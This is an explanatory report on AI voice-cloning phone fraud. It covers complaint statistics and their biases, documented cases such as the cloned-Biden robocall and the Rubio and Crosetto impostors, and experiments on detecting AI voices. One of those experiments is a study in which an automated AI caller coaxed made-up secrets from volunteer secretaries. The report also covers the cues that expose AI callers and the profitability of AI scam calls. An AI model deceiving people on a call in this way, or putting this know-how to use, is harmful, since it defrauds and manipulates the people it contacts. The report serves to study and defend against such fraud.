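The headline of the National Consumers League's press release *Top Ten Scams Report* includes the words "as AI-Powered Fraud Surges". The League's evidence was an 85.6% rise in complaints about phishing and spoofing and a general observation that scammers increasingly use AI to write better pitches. The underlying report, *Top Scams of 2025* (2026), analyses 1,376 voluntarily submitted complaints, which the League says are not a nationally representative sample of victims.

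### Counting calls

None of these series gives the share of unknown calls that are scams, because complaints cover only the bad calls and the share also depends on how many honest calls there were. The FCC also takes complaints, but about unwanted calls, whether or not they caused a loss. FCC chairman Carr (2026), in *Statement of Chairman Brendan Carr*, called illegal robocalls the agency's top consumer protection priority and said it had removed nearly 1,400 phone companies from the database they need to be in to pass calls along US networks. That figure measures enforcement, and it is hard to say how many calls the removals stopped.

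The FTC received more complaints about violations of its Do Not Call Registry, a list of numbers whose owners don't want sales calls, in fiscal year 2025 than in the year before. People may have received more of these calls or become less patient with them.

The monthly totals of US robocalls that newspapers quote come mostly from companies that make call-blocking apps. These companies count the robocalls that reach their users, sort them into types such as reminders, sales calls and scams, and use the counts to estimate a national total. People who install a call blocker probably get more unwanted calls than average, which would push the estimate up. Scam calls that humans dial by hand aren't robocalls, so the totals miss them. AI callers may also make the sorting less accurate, because software can recognise a repeated recording more easily than a conversation that changes with each call.

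Phone companies are in a better position to count scam calls, since they carry them. A congressional committee has asked AT&T, Verizon and T-Mobile how many scam calls and texts they block, according to JBizNews' *Congressional Committee Asks Telecoms To Do More To Prevent Scams*. But their answers would cover only the calls their systems judged to be scams.

### Surveys by security companies

Surveys by companies that sell fraud protection tend to find that a sizeable share of adults have encountered an AI voice scam. Complaints suggest a much smaller share. Even if only 4.8% of cases were reported, the 22,364 complaints in the FBI's AI category would represent about 466,000 people, or fewer than one American adult in 500, and most of those cases did not involve a phone call.

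Part of the gap between survey and complaint figures comes from unreported calls. Surveys include people who heard a suspicious voice and hung up, and hardly any of them would file a complaint. But survey wording can also make a small number look much larger. Suppose 1% of adults received a call with a cloned voice last year. If a survey asks whether "you or someone you know" received one, and each person would know about ten other people's experiences, about 10% would answer yes.

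Mistaken answers also inflate survey estimates of rare events. Suppose 10 of 1,000 people have received a scam call that used a cloned voice, and all 10 report it. If 5% of the other 990 wrongly believe they received one, they add about 50 reports, and the survey estimate is 6% instead of 1%. About five in six of the people who say yes are wrong. People who were fooled by a cloned voice and never found out will say no, which lowers the estimate, but when the event is rare, false reports can easily outnumber these missed cases. Sampling adds to the problem if people who answer online surveys about scams are more interested in scams than other people are.

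A security company benefits from a large figure, and it chooses the survey question and decides whether to publish the result. It can still ask a good question, but these are reasons to check the exact wording and the sample before quoting the result.

Reported losses are large enough to justify caution about unknown callers even if nobody had ever cloned a voice. The lack of a separate figure for AI-voice fraud therefore matters less to people answering the phone than to lawmakers who want to know whether such fraud is growing. They can't yet tell from the FBI's AI label, which has existed for only a year and covers far more than voices.

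## Documented cases of AI voices used to deceive by phone

Complaint totals rarely show whether a voice was cloned, but investigators can sometimes find out by tracing a case to the person who made the recording. The best documented case began in New Hampshire in January 2024, when political consultant Steve Kramer arranged for thousands of voters to receive a call that used a cloned version of President Biden's voice.

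### The fake Biden calls

On the Saturday morning before New Hampshire's presidential primary on Tuesday 23 January, Kramer emailed a script to a New Orleans magician who knew how to use AI software. According to the FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024), the magician sent back two versions of the recording a little over an hour later. He had made them with software from ElevenLabs, a company that sells AI voices, and Kramer's father paid the magician $150 on his son's behalf.

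The fake Biden began by complaining that Republicans were trying to draw Democrats into their primary. "What a bunch of malarkey," he added, a phrase Kramer chose because he considered "malarkey" Biden's signature word. He then told voters, "It's important that you save your vote for the November election," falsely implying that people who voted in the primary could not also vote in November.

Kramer gave a list of likely Democratic voters to Voice Broadcasting, a company that sends recorded phone messages. On the Sunday evening, the company made 9,581 calls in about an hour, playing the message to people who picked up and leaving it on answering machines. Nobody knows how many voters listened. Kramer told investigators that he had sent the call to 5,000 people, and Nomorobo, a call-blocking company, estimated between 5,000 and 25,000 calls.

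Kramer also had Voice Broadcasting use the mobile number of a former chair of the state Democratic Party as the caller ID. Biden wasn't on the ballot, and the former chair was helping to run a write-in campaign for him. Kramer found the number in federal campaign finance records. He explained later that people in New Hampshire are more likely to answer a local number. With his permission, Voice Broadcasting added a sentence telling listeners to call that number if they wanted no more calls.

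The spoofed number exposed the fraud almost immediately, because anyone who called it back reached its real owner, the former party chair. The first person to call back did so at about 6:17 p.m., minutes after the calls began, and the chair received ten more calls by about 8 p.m. One woman said she had received a call from President Biden and asked to be taken off the list. The former chair reported the fraudulent calls to the state attorney general the next morning.

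### Tracing the calls

A phone company can identify the company that passed it a call, so investigators can trace the call back even if the displayed number is false. According to the New Hampshire Attorney General's Office's *Voter Suppression AI Robocall Investigation Update* (2024), the state asked the Industry Traceback Group, an industry body that does this work, to trace specific calls. The trace led to Lingo Telecom, the Texas phone company where many of the calls had entered the network, and then to its customer Life Corporation. Life Corporation shared owners with Voice Broadcasting, whose client was Kramer.

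The attorney general named Life Corporation on 6 February, 16 days after the calls. Kramer had assured the magician that nobody could trace a spoofed call. The magician went to NBC News later that month, and Kramer, who had stayed silent until then, admitted responsibility three days later.

The calls had also passed the phone network's check against spoofing. US phone companies attach one of three ratings to a call to show how much they know about the caller. The top rating means the company knows its customer and has verified the customer's link to the number. The FCC's *Order* (2024) settling the case against Lingo found that Lingo had given this rating to 3,978 of the fake Biden calls without doing its own check of the number. Lingo had relied on Life Corporation's written assurance that it verified its clients' numbers, and on 16 years of dealings with the company.

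The FCC (2024) said that the wrong rating made other phone companies less likely to detect the spoofing. It proposed a $2 million fine, and in August 2024 Lingo settled for $1 million and agreed to tighten its procedures. One FCC commissioner criticised the case, saying that the agency had never required more checking than Lingo did. If that is right, Lingo had a good defence, but it also means that a call could get the top rating on a customer's word.

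### What happened to Kramer

In September 2024 the FCC fined Kramer $6 million under the Truth in Caller ID Act, which bans the use of false caller information with intent to defraud or cause harm. It verified 3,000 of the calls, charged $1,000 for each and doubled the total because of the gravity of the offence. The fine was for the false caller ID, so it would have been just as lawful if a human impressionist had recorded the message. The FCC did not have to show that the calls had fooled anyone, because the act requires only intent.

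Kramer has refused to pay his FCC fine, and a June 2026 Supreme Court ruling made his position easier. The court held that an FCC fine is not binding until the Justice Department sues and wins before a jury, which need not defer to the FCC's findings, as the Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) explains. Until then, nonpayment brings no interest or penalty. The Justice Department has five years from the date of a fine to sue, so it has until September 2029 in Kramer's case. It has won such cases before, including a penalty of nearly $10 million against a man named Rhodes for thousands of spoofed calls.

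New Hampshire also prosecuted Kramer, on 11 felony charges of voter suppression and 11 lesser charges of impersonating a candidate. According to *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden* (Ramer, 2025), he admitted arranging the calls but said he had wanted to warn people about AI, calling it "my one good deed this year". His lawyers argued that the voter suppression law didn't apply because the national Democratic Party hadn't sanctioned the primary. They added that Biden wasn't a declared candidate in it and that the message never gave his name. In June 2025 the jury acquitted Kramer on all 22 charges. The verdict doesn't suggest that the voice was real, since he had admitted arranging the calls.

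Three voters and the League of Women Voters, a civic group, had meanwhile sued Kramer. The U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* (2025) explained that his acquittal didn't protect him because a civil claim only has to be more likely true than not, while a criminal charge must be proved beyond reasonable doubt. Kramer never appeared, so the court accepted the voters' allegations as true without a trial. Each voter was entitled to $500 under federal robocall law and $2,000 under two state laws, and the court tripled the total to $7,500 because Kramer had acted knowingly. The November 2025 judgment also banned him from repeating the conduct anywhere in the country. Kramer told *Insurance Journal* (2025) that he wouldn't pay the damages either.

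The company that carried the calls has agreed to pay $1 million, but the man who planned them refuses to pay anything. Having to disclose the AI voice probably would not have stopped him, because he was already breaking a state law that requires recorded political messages to identify who is behind them.

According to the court papers, all three voters who sued realised that the caller wasn't Biden, and all three voted. They are hardly typical, since people who sue over a fake call must have found out that it was fake, but nobody has measured how many others stayed at home. The case proves that one person could get a message in a cloned voice made and sent to thousands of voters in 36 hours, by the League of Women Voters' account, but it doesn't prove that the voice persuaded them.

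### Proving that a voice was cloned

The evidence that software produced the fake Biden voice is unusually strong. The magician described making the recording, and investigators obtained the emails he had attached it to and a record of the $150 payment. Pindrop, a company that sells software for detecting fake voices, analysed the recording and concluded that it came from ElevenLabs. The White House confirmed that Biden hadn't recorded it. The FCC also cited news reports that the voice resembled Biden's, but this is weak evidence, because a good impressionist would also have sounded like him.

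Pindrop's forensic result would have been less convincing without so much other evidence pointing the same way. Suppose a test recognises 90% of AI voices and wrongly flags 10% of human ones. If 50 of 100 suspicious recordings are AI voices, the test flags 45 of them and 5 human voices, so a positive result is right 90% of the time. If only 10 of the 100 are AI voices, it flags 9 of them and 9 human voices, so a positive result is right only half the time.

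Testing whether a voice is AI-generated also requires a recording. The fake Biden robocall left thousands of copies on answering machines, but a fraudster's live call to one person usually leaves none. The cases investigators can prove are therefore likely to be mass robocalls and voicemails, which are not the calls that cost individuals the most money.

### The calls posing as Marco Rubio

In mid-June 2025 an impostor opened an account on the messaging app Signal in the name of US Secretary of State Marco Rubio and used it to contact three foreign ministers, a US governor and a member of Congress. KSL's *Rubio impersonator using AI contacted foreign ministers, cable says* reported that at least two of them received voicemails in an AI-generated voice. Bloomberg Government's *Rubio Impostor Used AI, Signal to Contact Foreign Officials* (2025) quoted a State Department cable of 3 July that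 warned diplomats about the messages and judged that the sender "likely aimed to manipulate targeted individuals". The impostor sought access to information or accounts, and no report mentions a request for money.

Voicemail suits this kind of fraud because the impostor doesn't have to answer questions in Rubio's voice, and a foreign minister may not find it odd that a busy colleague left a message. The account's display name was an email address that ASIS International, an association of security professionals, described as not working, so anyone who wrote to it would have had a clue that something was wrong.

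It is unclear whether the messages came close to succeeding. Fortune (2025) noted that the cable didn't identify the recipients, and two days later, Goldman (2025) wrote in the same magazine that there was no public evidence of how they had responded. At the time, US authorities hadn't identified the sender.

The claim that the voice was synthetic rests on a statement by the State Department. This is stronger evidence than a victim's impression, because the department presumably had access to the voicemails and to Rubio, who could say that he hadn't left them. But his denial shows only that the messages were fake, and the reports don't cover how officials ruled out a human mimic.

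### Frauds on a businessman and a company

A few months earlier, in February 2025, fraudsters in Italy used the voice of the defence minister, Guido Crosetto, to ask rich business people for money. Their targets included the fashion designer Giorgio Armani and Massimo Moratti, the former owner of the football club Inter Milan, who sent almost €1 million to a foreign account. The caller told Moratti that the government needed help to free Italian journalists held captive in the Middle East and that the Bank of Italy would repay him. Crosetto went public once he learned of the calls, and police found Moratti's money in a Dutch account and froze it.

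Moratti said that it had all seemed real. That is good evidence that the imitation was convincing, but weaker evidence that software produced it. Crosetto often appears on Italian television, so a fraudster could have found plenty of his speech to clone or to practise mimicking.

News reports often describe a 2019 fraud as the first theft with a cloned voice, though the evidence that AI was used is the victim's account of what he heard. The head of a British energy company took a call from someone he believed to be his boss at the German parent company and sent €220,000 to a supposed supplier in Hungary. He recognised the boss's slight German accent and the melody of his voice. When the caller rang again from an Austrian number to ask for a second payment, the executive became suspicious and didn't send it. The first payment had already moved on to Mexico. The company's insurer, Euler Hermes,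 made the case public without naming the company and attributed the voice to AI based on the executive's account.

Both men spoke with the impostor on a live call. Imitating a voice live was unremarkable for voice-cloning software by 2025, but it would have been a considerable feat in 2019, which is a reason for some caution about the claim that AI was used in the British case.

### A family-emergency call

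In July 2025 Sharon Brightwell of Dover, Florida, answered a call from what sounded like her daughter, crying. The voice said that she had been in a car crash and had injured a pregnant woman. A man then came on the line, said he was her daughter's lawyer and asked for $15,000 in cash for bail. Brightwell withdrew the money and gave it to a driver who came to collect it. Someone then called again to say that the unborn child had died and to demand another $30,000. Before she paid, her grandson and a family friend reached her real daughter, who was at work and unharmed.

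Brightwell was sure she had heard her daughter, and the family suspected that the fraudsters had cloned the voice from videos posted online. They may well be right, since a few seconds of speech is now enough to clone a voice. But the caller only had to cry and say a few sentences before the lawyer took over, and without a recording nobody can tell whether the voice was cloned.

### The same frauds with human voices

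Fraudsters were using this story about a car crash and bail long before they could clone voices. In March 2025, US prosecutors in Vermont announced charges against 25 Canadians for allegedly taking more than $21 million from older Americans in over 40 states. According to the prosecutors, the group worked from call centres in and around Montreal between 2021 and 2024. One caller pretended to be a grandchild who had been arrested after a crash, and an accomplice played the lawyer. They told victims that a court order barred victims from discussing the case, then sent someone posing as a bail agent to collect cash from their homes.

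The prosecutors attributed the alleged fraud to people on the phone, not to cloned voices. This single group's alleged takings average about $7 million a year over three years, more than the $5 million in losses the FBI recorded for distress scams in the whole of the US in 2025.

The Montreal script matches Brightwell's calls. If strangers could convince hundreds of grandparents with only a tearful voice and a bad line, a victim's certainty that she heard her own child isn't proof that the voice was cloned. Cloning may well raise the success rate, or let fraudsters deceive people who would have noticed a stranger's voice. Measuring that would require comparing similar people who heard cloned and human voices, and no case provides such a comparison.

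Kramer's calls have a counterpart that used a human voice. In 2020 two political hoaxers, Jacob Wohl and Jack Burkman, sent tens of thousands of people in majority-Black areas robocalls falsely warning that voting by mail could lead to arrest and debt collection. ABC News' *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* (2026) reported that the pair faced criminal charges and a fine of about $5.1 million. Their calls went to more people than Kramer's and tried to frighten them without imitating a president's voice.

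### How far case reports can be trusted

One well-documented case is enough to prove that something is possible. Kramer's emails show that a person with no technical skill can buy a usable imitation of a president's voice for $150, and Moratti's transfer shows that a convincing voice with a good story can persuade an experienced businessman to send a fortune. Cases also provide details about how a fraud works that are not found in complaint forms. For example, Brightwell's caller used the voice for only a few moments, and the British executive balked when a second demand came from the wrong country.

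But documented cases can't show how often these calls happen or succeed, because people who hang up on a fraudster have little to tell a reporter. Suppose one fraudster makes 1,000 calls with a cloned voice and another makes two, and each deceives one person. Each leads to one newspaper story, though the second fraudster's success rate is 500 times as high.

Reporters are also more likely to cover cases involving famous names, large sums or new technology, so a minister's cloned voice gets more attention than a man reading from a script. Victims who suspect AI are also more likely to get a hearing. The number of published cases could therefore rise simply because journalists and victims have become more interested in AI. However, companies that lose money have good reasons to keep quiet, as the British company did about its name. These biases work in opposite directions, and the cases alone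 don't show which is larger.

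## Experiments on recognising AI voices and resisting scam calls

Unlike case reports, experiments can compare AI voices with human ones. Researchers have played recordings to volunteers and asked them whose voice they heard or whether it was AI-generated. They have also made simulated scam calls and counted how many people gave something away.

### Sensitivity and bias

Mai, Bray and colleagues (2023) ran one of the larger early listening tests, reported in *Warning*, with 529 people in English or Mandarin. About half of them heard 20 clips of 2 to 11 seconds, one at a time, and decided whether each was real or fake. In each language, the real clips came from one woman reading sentences aloud, and a speech model trained on her recordings produced the fakes. Listeners caught 73% of the fakes, but they also called 32% of the real clips fake.

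The 73% is the share of fake clips that listeners identified as fake (the hit rate), and the 32% is the share of real clips they mistook for fakes (the false-alarm rate). Both are needed to judge how well listeners could tell the two apart, since someone who called every clip fake would catch all the fakes.

Psychologists therefore separate sensitivity, which is the ability to tell fakes from real clips, from bias, which is a leaning towards one answer whatever the clip. The usual measure of sensitivity is d′ ("d prime"):

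d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. The listeners in this test score 0.61 − (−0.46), or about 1.1. Someone who labels 90% of the fakes and 90% of the real clips as fake scores 0. A more suspicious listener with the same d′ of 1.1 could catch 90% of the fakes, but would also label nearly 60% of the real clips as fake.

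The other half of the participants heard the same sentence twice, once from the woman and once from the software, and picked out the fake 86% of the time. People answering the phone can't make that comparison. The speech model was also already an old design in 2023, so these results are mostly useful as a starting point.

### Cloned voices

When a caller claims to be someone's daughter, whether the voice sounds like hers matters more than whether it sounds human. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) tested whether clones sound like the people they copy, using clones of 220 American speakers made with ElevenLabs software. They played 304 listeners pairs of clips with different words and asked whether the same person was speaking in both, without mentioning that any of the voices might be AI-generated.

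The typical listener judged a real clip and a clone of that speaker's voice to be the same person 83% of the time. The figure was 100% for two real clips of one speaker and 11% for clips of two different people with similar voices. All of the speakers were strangers to the listeners. A mother knows her daughter's voice far better, but she has to compare the caller with a memory rather than with a clip she has just heard.

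The researchers asked another 300 people to judge single clips as real or AI-generated. Participants correctly identified 61% of the clones and mistook 33% of the real voices for AI, giving a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.7.

Most of the clips were a few seconds long, and listeners did better with longer ones and with spontaneous speech. In a follow-up with 30 listeners, median accuracy was 57% for scripted clips, 77% for unscripted ones and 83% for clips that combined the two. Barrington and colleagues suggest that people who suspect a fraud should ask open-ended questions to keep the caller talking. However, the software in this experiment read out words that a person had spoken spontaneously, so the result is weak evidence about answers that an AI caller would make up. A longer conversation also gives a fraudster more time to persuade the person they have called.

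*Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025) compared voice clones with stock AI voices, which don't imitate anyone. Each of the first two experiments had 50 listeners, who heard one sentence from each of 40 human and 40 AI voices. In the experiment with stock voices, listeners called 81% of the human voices and 41% of the AI voices human, with a d′ (a measure of how well they told the two apart) of 1.30. In the experiment with clones, they called 62% of the human voices and 58% of the AI voices human, with a d′ of 0.10, too small to distinguish from guessing.

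Both experiments used the same human recordings, but listeners judged 81% of them human when the other voices were stock AI voices and 62% when they were clones. Hearing convincing fakes seems to have made listeners doubt real people. A third experiment mixed all three kinds of voice, and listeners judged 72% of the human voices, 70% of the clones and 39% of the stock voices to be human.

If the pattern holds on the phone, people will recognise an honest company's stock voice as AI-generated more often than a fraudster's clone of a relative. People can also recognise an AI voice without distrusting it. Before they learned that some of the voices were AI-generated, listeners rated the stock voices slightly more trustworthy than the human ones (58 versus 54 on a 100-point scale).

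Lavan and colleagues added to this difficulty by removing breaths, clicks and background noise from every clip, including the human ones. On a real call, those sounds might show that the caller is a person.

### Have listeners become more suspicious?

*Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026) repeated, with newer software, a 2021 online game in which players judged whether clips were real or fake. The 1,768 players made 35,532 judgments, with fakes from 138 speech systems. They caught about the same share of fakes as players had in 2021 (71.2%, compared with 72.9%), but they accepted only 64.1% of real clips as real, down from 72.7%. The researchers conclude that people haven't become worse at hearing fakes but have come to distrust real speech.

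That conclusion is only partly right. About half of the clips were fake, which implies that players called roughly 50% of all clips fake in 2021 and 54% in 2026, a small rise in suspicion. But d′ also fell from about 1.2 to 0.9. Players caught the same share of fakes while rejecting more real clips, so they had become worse at telling the two apart, probably because the fakes had improved. The newer game also took some of its real clips from collections published after 2021, and these may sound stranger.

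Detection rates varied widely by type of software. Players caught about three-quarters of the fakes made with older designs, but only 61% of those made with commercial services, which anyone can buy.

Suspicious listeners can identify most of the AI voices in scam calls without being able to tell them from human ones, because they take most voices to be AI. In *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks* (Heiding, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2026), 4,100 US adults each judged one recording or transcript, most of them of scam calls. According to the team's summary, *AI voice phishing performs on par with human scammers* (2026), listeners identified 70% of the AI voices, close to the players' 71%, but recognised only 24% to 46% of the human voices as human. If the rest all answered "AI", the false-alarm rate was between 54% and 76%, and sensitivity (d′) was close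 to zero.

In a much smaller test that also used scam scripts, *Can You Tell It's AI?*, Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) played 22 people the first 10 to 15 seconds of 16 scam calls about matters such as bank fraud and lottery prizes. Human speakers had recorded half of the clips, and software had produced the other half from the same scripts. Listeners' ability to tell the two apart (d′) was again about zero. The most common answer was "human" for 6 of the 8 AI clips and "AI" for 5 of the 8 human clips. The researchers describe the overall accuracy of 37.5% as "below chance", but they counted "unsure" as a wrong answer, so this doesn't show that people did worse than guessing.

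### Conversations are easier to judge than clips

An AI caller has to listen and reply as well as sound human. For *Human or Machine?* (2026), Li, Gao and colleagues recorded 28 people in short conversations with nine speech systems from 2025 and collected similar conversations between people. They told the systems to play human roles, such as a friend back from a holiday, and discarded recordings in which a system revealed that it was a machine. In an online game, 397 judges then listened to conversations and decided whether the second speaker was a human or a machine.

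Judges took the AI systems for human 7% to 31% of the time, depending on the system, compared with 87% for real people in English and 70% in Chinese. People who rated the conversations in detail found the systems nearly as good as humans at logic and at remembering what the other speaker had said. The systems were weaker in rhythm, stress and emotion, and they seldom used fillers or audible breaths.

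The researchers also used text-to-speech software to produce both sides of some conversations from scripts. In 2025, these scripted conversations fooled judges more often than most of the live systems did. Newer systems are probably harder to spot.

| Study | AI voices | AI voices called AI | Human voices called AI | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mai and colleagues | One imitated reader per language | 73% | 32% | 1.1 |
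| Barrington and colleagues | Clones | 61% | 33% | 0.7 |
| Lavan and colleagues | Stock voices | 59% | 19% | 1.3 |
| Lavan and colleagues | Clones | 42% | 38% | 0.1 |
| Müller and Choong | 138 speech systems | 71% | 36% | 0.9 |
| Heiding and colleagues | Mostly scam calls | 70% | 54–76% | −0.2 to 0.4 |
| Li and colleagues | Live conversations | 69–93% | 13% (English), 30% (Chinese) | 1.0 to 2.6 |

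The d′ values for stock voices and clones in the third and fourth rows are averages over individual listeners. The others are approximate values calculated from the overall rates.

In the invented example of 100 unknown calls, 14 callers use an AI voice and 86 a human one. A listener who did as well as the players in the 2026 game would flag about 10 of the AI voices and 31 of the human ones as artificial, so three in four of the callers she flagged would be people. If, for each kind of voice, she flags scammers and honest callers equally often, the chance of a scam is 23% for the calls she flags and 18% for the others. If she identified every voice correctly, the chances would be 43% and 16%. At the stakes assumed in the example, a person should hang up whenever the chance of a scam is above about 17%, so this listener should hang up whether or not the voice sounds artificial to her.

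### The cues people use

Listeners can usually explain their judgments, but their explanations aren't much help in telling whether those judgments are correct. Participants in the test by Mai and colleagues mentioned pauses, tone and intonation both when they were right and when they were wrong.

Many people take imperfect speech as a sign that a voice is human. In the test with scam scripts, participants trusted "um", stutters and changes of pace, and distrusted voices that were "too smooth". Bhatti and colleagues had written the same fillers and pauses into the AI and the human versions, so these cues couldn't distinguish the two. Human readers who spoke flatly came across as machines. Some participants ignored the voice and reasoned that a bank would probably use an automated system.

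Listeners in the study of clones most often mentioned inflection, breathing and background noise. Background noise, when measured, made no significant difference to accuracy, and it is likely to be an even worse guide on the phone. The best fifth of listeners relied on the pace of speech more often than the worst fifth, who relied as much on breathing as on inflection. This doesn't prove that listening to pace improves accuracy, since people with a good ear may simply notice different things.

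### Training, experience and age

Training has helped a little at best. Mai and colleagues gave half of their participants five examples of fakes beforehand, which raised a confidence-weighted accuracy score by just under 4 percentage points. Replaying the clips didn't help, nor did spending longer on the task. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, brief training changed how listeners' brains responded to AI speech but didn't make them any better at telling it from human speech.

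Players of the online game learned the right answer after every clip, a form of practice that people don't get when they answer real calls. Their accuracy was 67% in the first five rounds and 71% after more than 15, with no improvement beyond about 20. Some of this gain may not reflect learning, because most players had left by then and those doing badly may have left first.

The evidence is mixed on whether experience with AI helps people recognise it. Among judges of live conversations, those who knew AI best were right 79% of the time, compared with 64% for those who knew it least. But in the study of scam recordings, people who often used AI were no better at identifying AI voices than people who never did. Regular users may recognise how an assistant converses but hear nothing odd in its voice.

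The findings on age are also mixed. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) cites the 2021 game, in which older players were easier to fool. Li and colleagues also found that younger judges did better, while Barrington and colleagues found no effect of age. Müller and Choong found none either, but they compared only people aged 18 to 49. People over 80, for whom fraud that starts by phone is the costliest kind, hardly feature in this research.

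### A recorded scam on 3,000 work phones

Failing to spot an AI voice does harm only if the person also does what the caller wants. *Users Really Do Answer Telephone Scams* (Tu, Doupé and colleagues, 2019) provides the best baseline for how often people comply. In March 2017, the researchers called the work phones of 3,000 staff and faculty at Arizona State University without warning them. The calls used an automatic dialler and a recorded message, not an AI conversation. The message claimed to come from the IRS, the US tax office, or from a payroll department, and asked people to press 1 and then enter the last four digits of their Social Security number. The researchers recorded only whether someone pressed a digit, and another message then told people that the call was an experiment.

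Of the people called, 148 (4.9%) entered digits. Excluding those who later said the call hadn't convinced them, the researchers estimated that they had possibly tricked 111 people (3.7%). Most of the calls reached voicemail, so the rate among people who heard the message was higher. Of the 256 who pressed 1, more than half went on to enter digits.

Each of ten versions of the call went to 300 phones. A synthetic voice possibly tricked 2 people and a recorded human voice 6. That gap could easily be chance, but eight people are also far too few to conclude that the voice makes no difference.

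The caller's story made a much clearer difference. Messages from the supposed tax office possibly tricked 3 of 600 people, and messages about pay at the university possibly tricked 39 of 600. ASU News' *Study reveals how phone phishing catches its prey* (2019) reported that most recipients of the tax calls who answered the survey already knew that the IRS doesn't make such calls. That knowledge protected them, and it works equally well against human and machine callers.

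The most successful version displayed the name "W-2 Administration", after a US tax form, on the phone's screen and possibly tricked 31 of 300 people. The same message without a name tricked 21. Tu and colleagues present the false caller ID as a key factor, but the difference wasn't statistically significant in their own test.

Another 112 people missed the call, rang back the number on their phone instead of one they already had, and heard the same scam.

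The experiment depended on deceiving people who hadn't agreed to take part. Some complained, and the university's ethics board paused the calls for about 12 hours before letting them continue.

### An AI caller and 240 volunteer secretaries

For *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (2024), Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues paid 240 volunteers to play a secretary at an invented company, because they considered it unethical to use an AI caller to get real secrets from real people. Each volunteer received three phone calls without knowing that the caller was an AI. Two were harmless, such as one from a courier who needed the company's address. In the third, the caller tried to get the chief executive's direct number or the secretary's password or Social Security number, all of them made up.

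The researchers gave four groups of 60 increasingly strong warnings:

| Instructions to the volunteers | Gave the sensitive information |
|---|---|
| Act as a professional secretary | 46 of 60 (77%) |
| Also, don't give confidential information to unknown callers | 35 of 60 (58%) |
| Also, examples such as passwords and direct numbers | 23 of 60 (38%) |
| Also, fraudsters have already targeted the company by phone | 20 of 60 (33%) |

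Overall, 124 of the 240 volunteers (52%) gave the information. The warnings more than halved the rate, and most of the reduction came from telling people not to disclose confidential information and from naming the kinds that count as confidential. Adding that the company had already been a target changed the result by only three people, which could be chance.

It is less clear that the warnings improved people's judgment. The distinction between sensitivity and bias applies to trust as well as to voices, since a secretary who refuses everybody stops scammers but also fails legitimate callers. Some volunteers in the later groups refused to give harmless callers even public information, such as the company's annual revenue, so at least part of the effect was general caution. However, of the 116 people who didn't give away the secret, 48 put the caller off, for example by offering to transfer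 the call or asking for an email, which was more useful than refusing.

After the calls, the researchers revealed that the caller was an AI and asked the volunteers when they had suspected it. About 82% said immediately or after a few exchanges. The true share is probably lower, because people who have just learned an answer tend to remember having known it. But if the volunteers' memories are right, at least 81 of them, a third of the total, both suspected an AI early on and gave away the information. Recognising an AI voice evidently didn't protect everyone. However, they may have suspected the AI in one call and given away the information in another, and a secretary may see nothing wrong with helping a machine.

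The volunteers most often said that the AI's voice and manner of speaking gave it away. One said that it spoke "more deliberately and measured than a human would". Others noticed that it was slow to answer, cut them off, or started talking when they paused to look something up. In a quarter of the calls, the average delay was more than 2.1 seconds. Faster replies and better handling of interruptions have since made these cues much less useful.

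Longer calls were slightly less likely to succeed, which the researchers took as a sign that more time helps people recognise a scam. But the AI caller was meant to end the call once it had succeeded, so successful calls would have been shorter anyway.

### Willingness to comply with a recorded scam

The study of 4,100 adults also asked people whether they would do what the caller wanted. Across five scams, 16.5% said that they would or might. The rate was highest, at 36%, for a call in the cloned voice of a sister in distress. That call differed from the others in its story as well as its voice, so the higher rate can't be attributed to cloning alone. Among calls in a human voice, the rate was 33% for a donation request and 24% for a story about a grandmother and the police.

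The best predictor of people's answers was how persuasive they found the caller, whether or not they thought it was an AI. This result is weaker than it seems, because finding a request persuasive is nearly the same as being willing to go along with it.

Heiding and colleagues conclude that the main danger is cheap automation rather than superhuman persuasion. They estimate that scam calls made by people on US wages would lose $27 an hour, while three of the six AI voice systems would make a profit of $1 to $3 an hour. AI callers may make phone fraud cheaper, but it was already profitable with human callers. The Montreal call centres allegedly took more than $21 million that way, which suggests that the estimate for people is too pessimistic.

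### From the experiment to a real call

People in listening tests know that some of the voices are fake, and usually about half are. The survey of AI voices reports that such advance knowledge affects how well people recognise fakes. The proportion of fakes may matter less. Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2024), in *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video*, varied the proportion in experiments with 2,215 people and found no significant effect on how well they told real speeches from fabricated ones. But all of these people were looking for fabrications, unlike someone who answers the phone while cooking. The 304 listeners who heard pairs of voices without being told about AI are a closer match to that person, and they usually accepted the clone.

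Lower sound quality probably also makes AI voices harder to recognise on the phone. Most of the listening tests used clean recordings, which listeners could often replay. A phone line removes high frequencies and adds noise, which hides flaws in an AI voice and makes human voices sound less natural. Listeners could therefore miss more AI voices and mistake more human voices for AI.

Emotion is harder to reproduce in an experiment. A volunteer who hears someone else's sister crying can judge the call calmly, and nobody is in danger. Panic would presumably make a real parent less critical, although a parent can also try to reach the child, as Sharon Brightwell's family did.

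Role-play could have made the volunteer secretaries disclose more or less than real employees would. They had nothing of their own to lose and had agreed to be helpful, which would make them disclose more. But they had also just read their instructions, while a real employee may have last been warned a year ago. Comparing their 52% with the 3.7% at Arizona State University can't show what AI adds, because the first is a share of volunteers who completed all their calls and the second is a share of phones, most of which went to voicemail.

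None of these researchers tried a conversational AI scam on people who weren't expecting one, so the earlier assumption that a scammer succeeds in 1% of conversations remains a guess. In the university experiment, a plain recording got four digits from more than 1% of the phones called. A fraudster would still have to turn those digits into money, and no experiment has measured how often that works.

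## Surveys and call records on how people treat unknown callers

Many people never judge an unknown caller's voice because they don't pick up. Pew Research Center's *Most Americans don't answer cellphone calls from unknown numbers* (2020) reports that eight in ten US adults in a web survey said they don't generally answer their mobile when an unknown number calls. Of all the adults surveyed, 67% said they let the phone ring but check for a voicemail, and 14% said they generally ignore the voicemail too.

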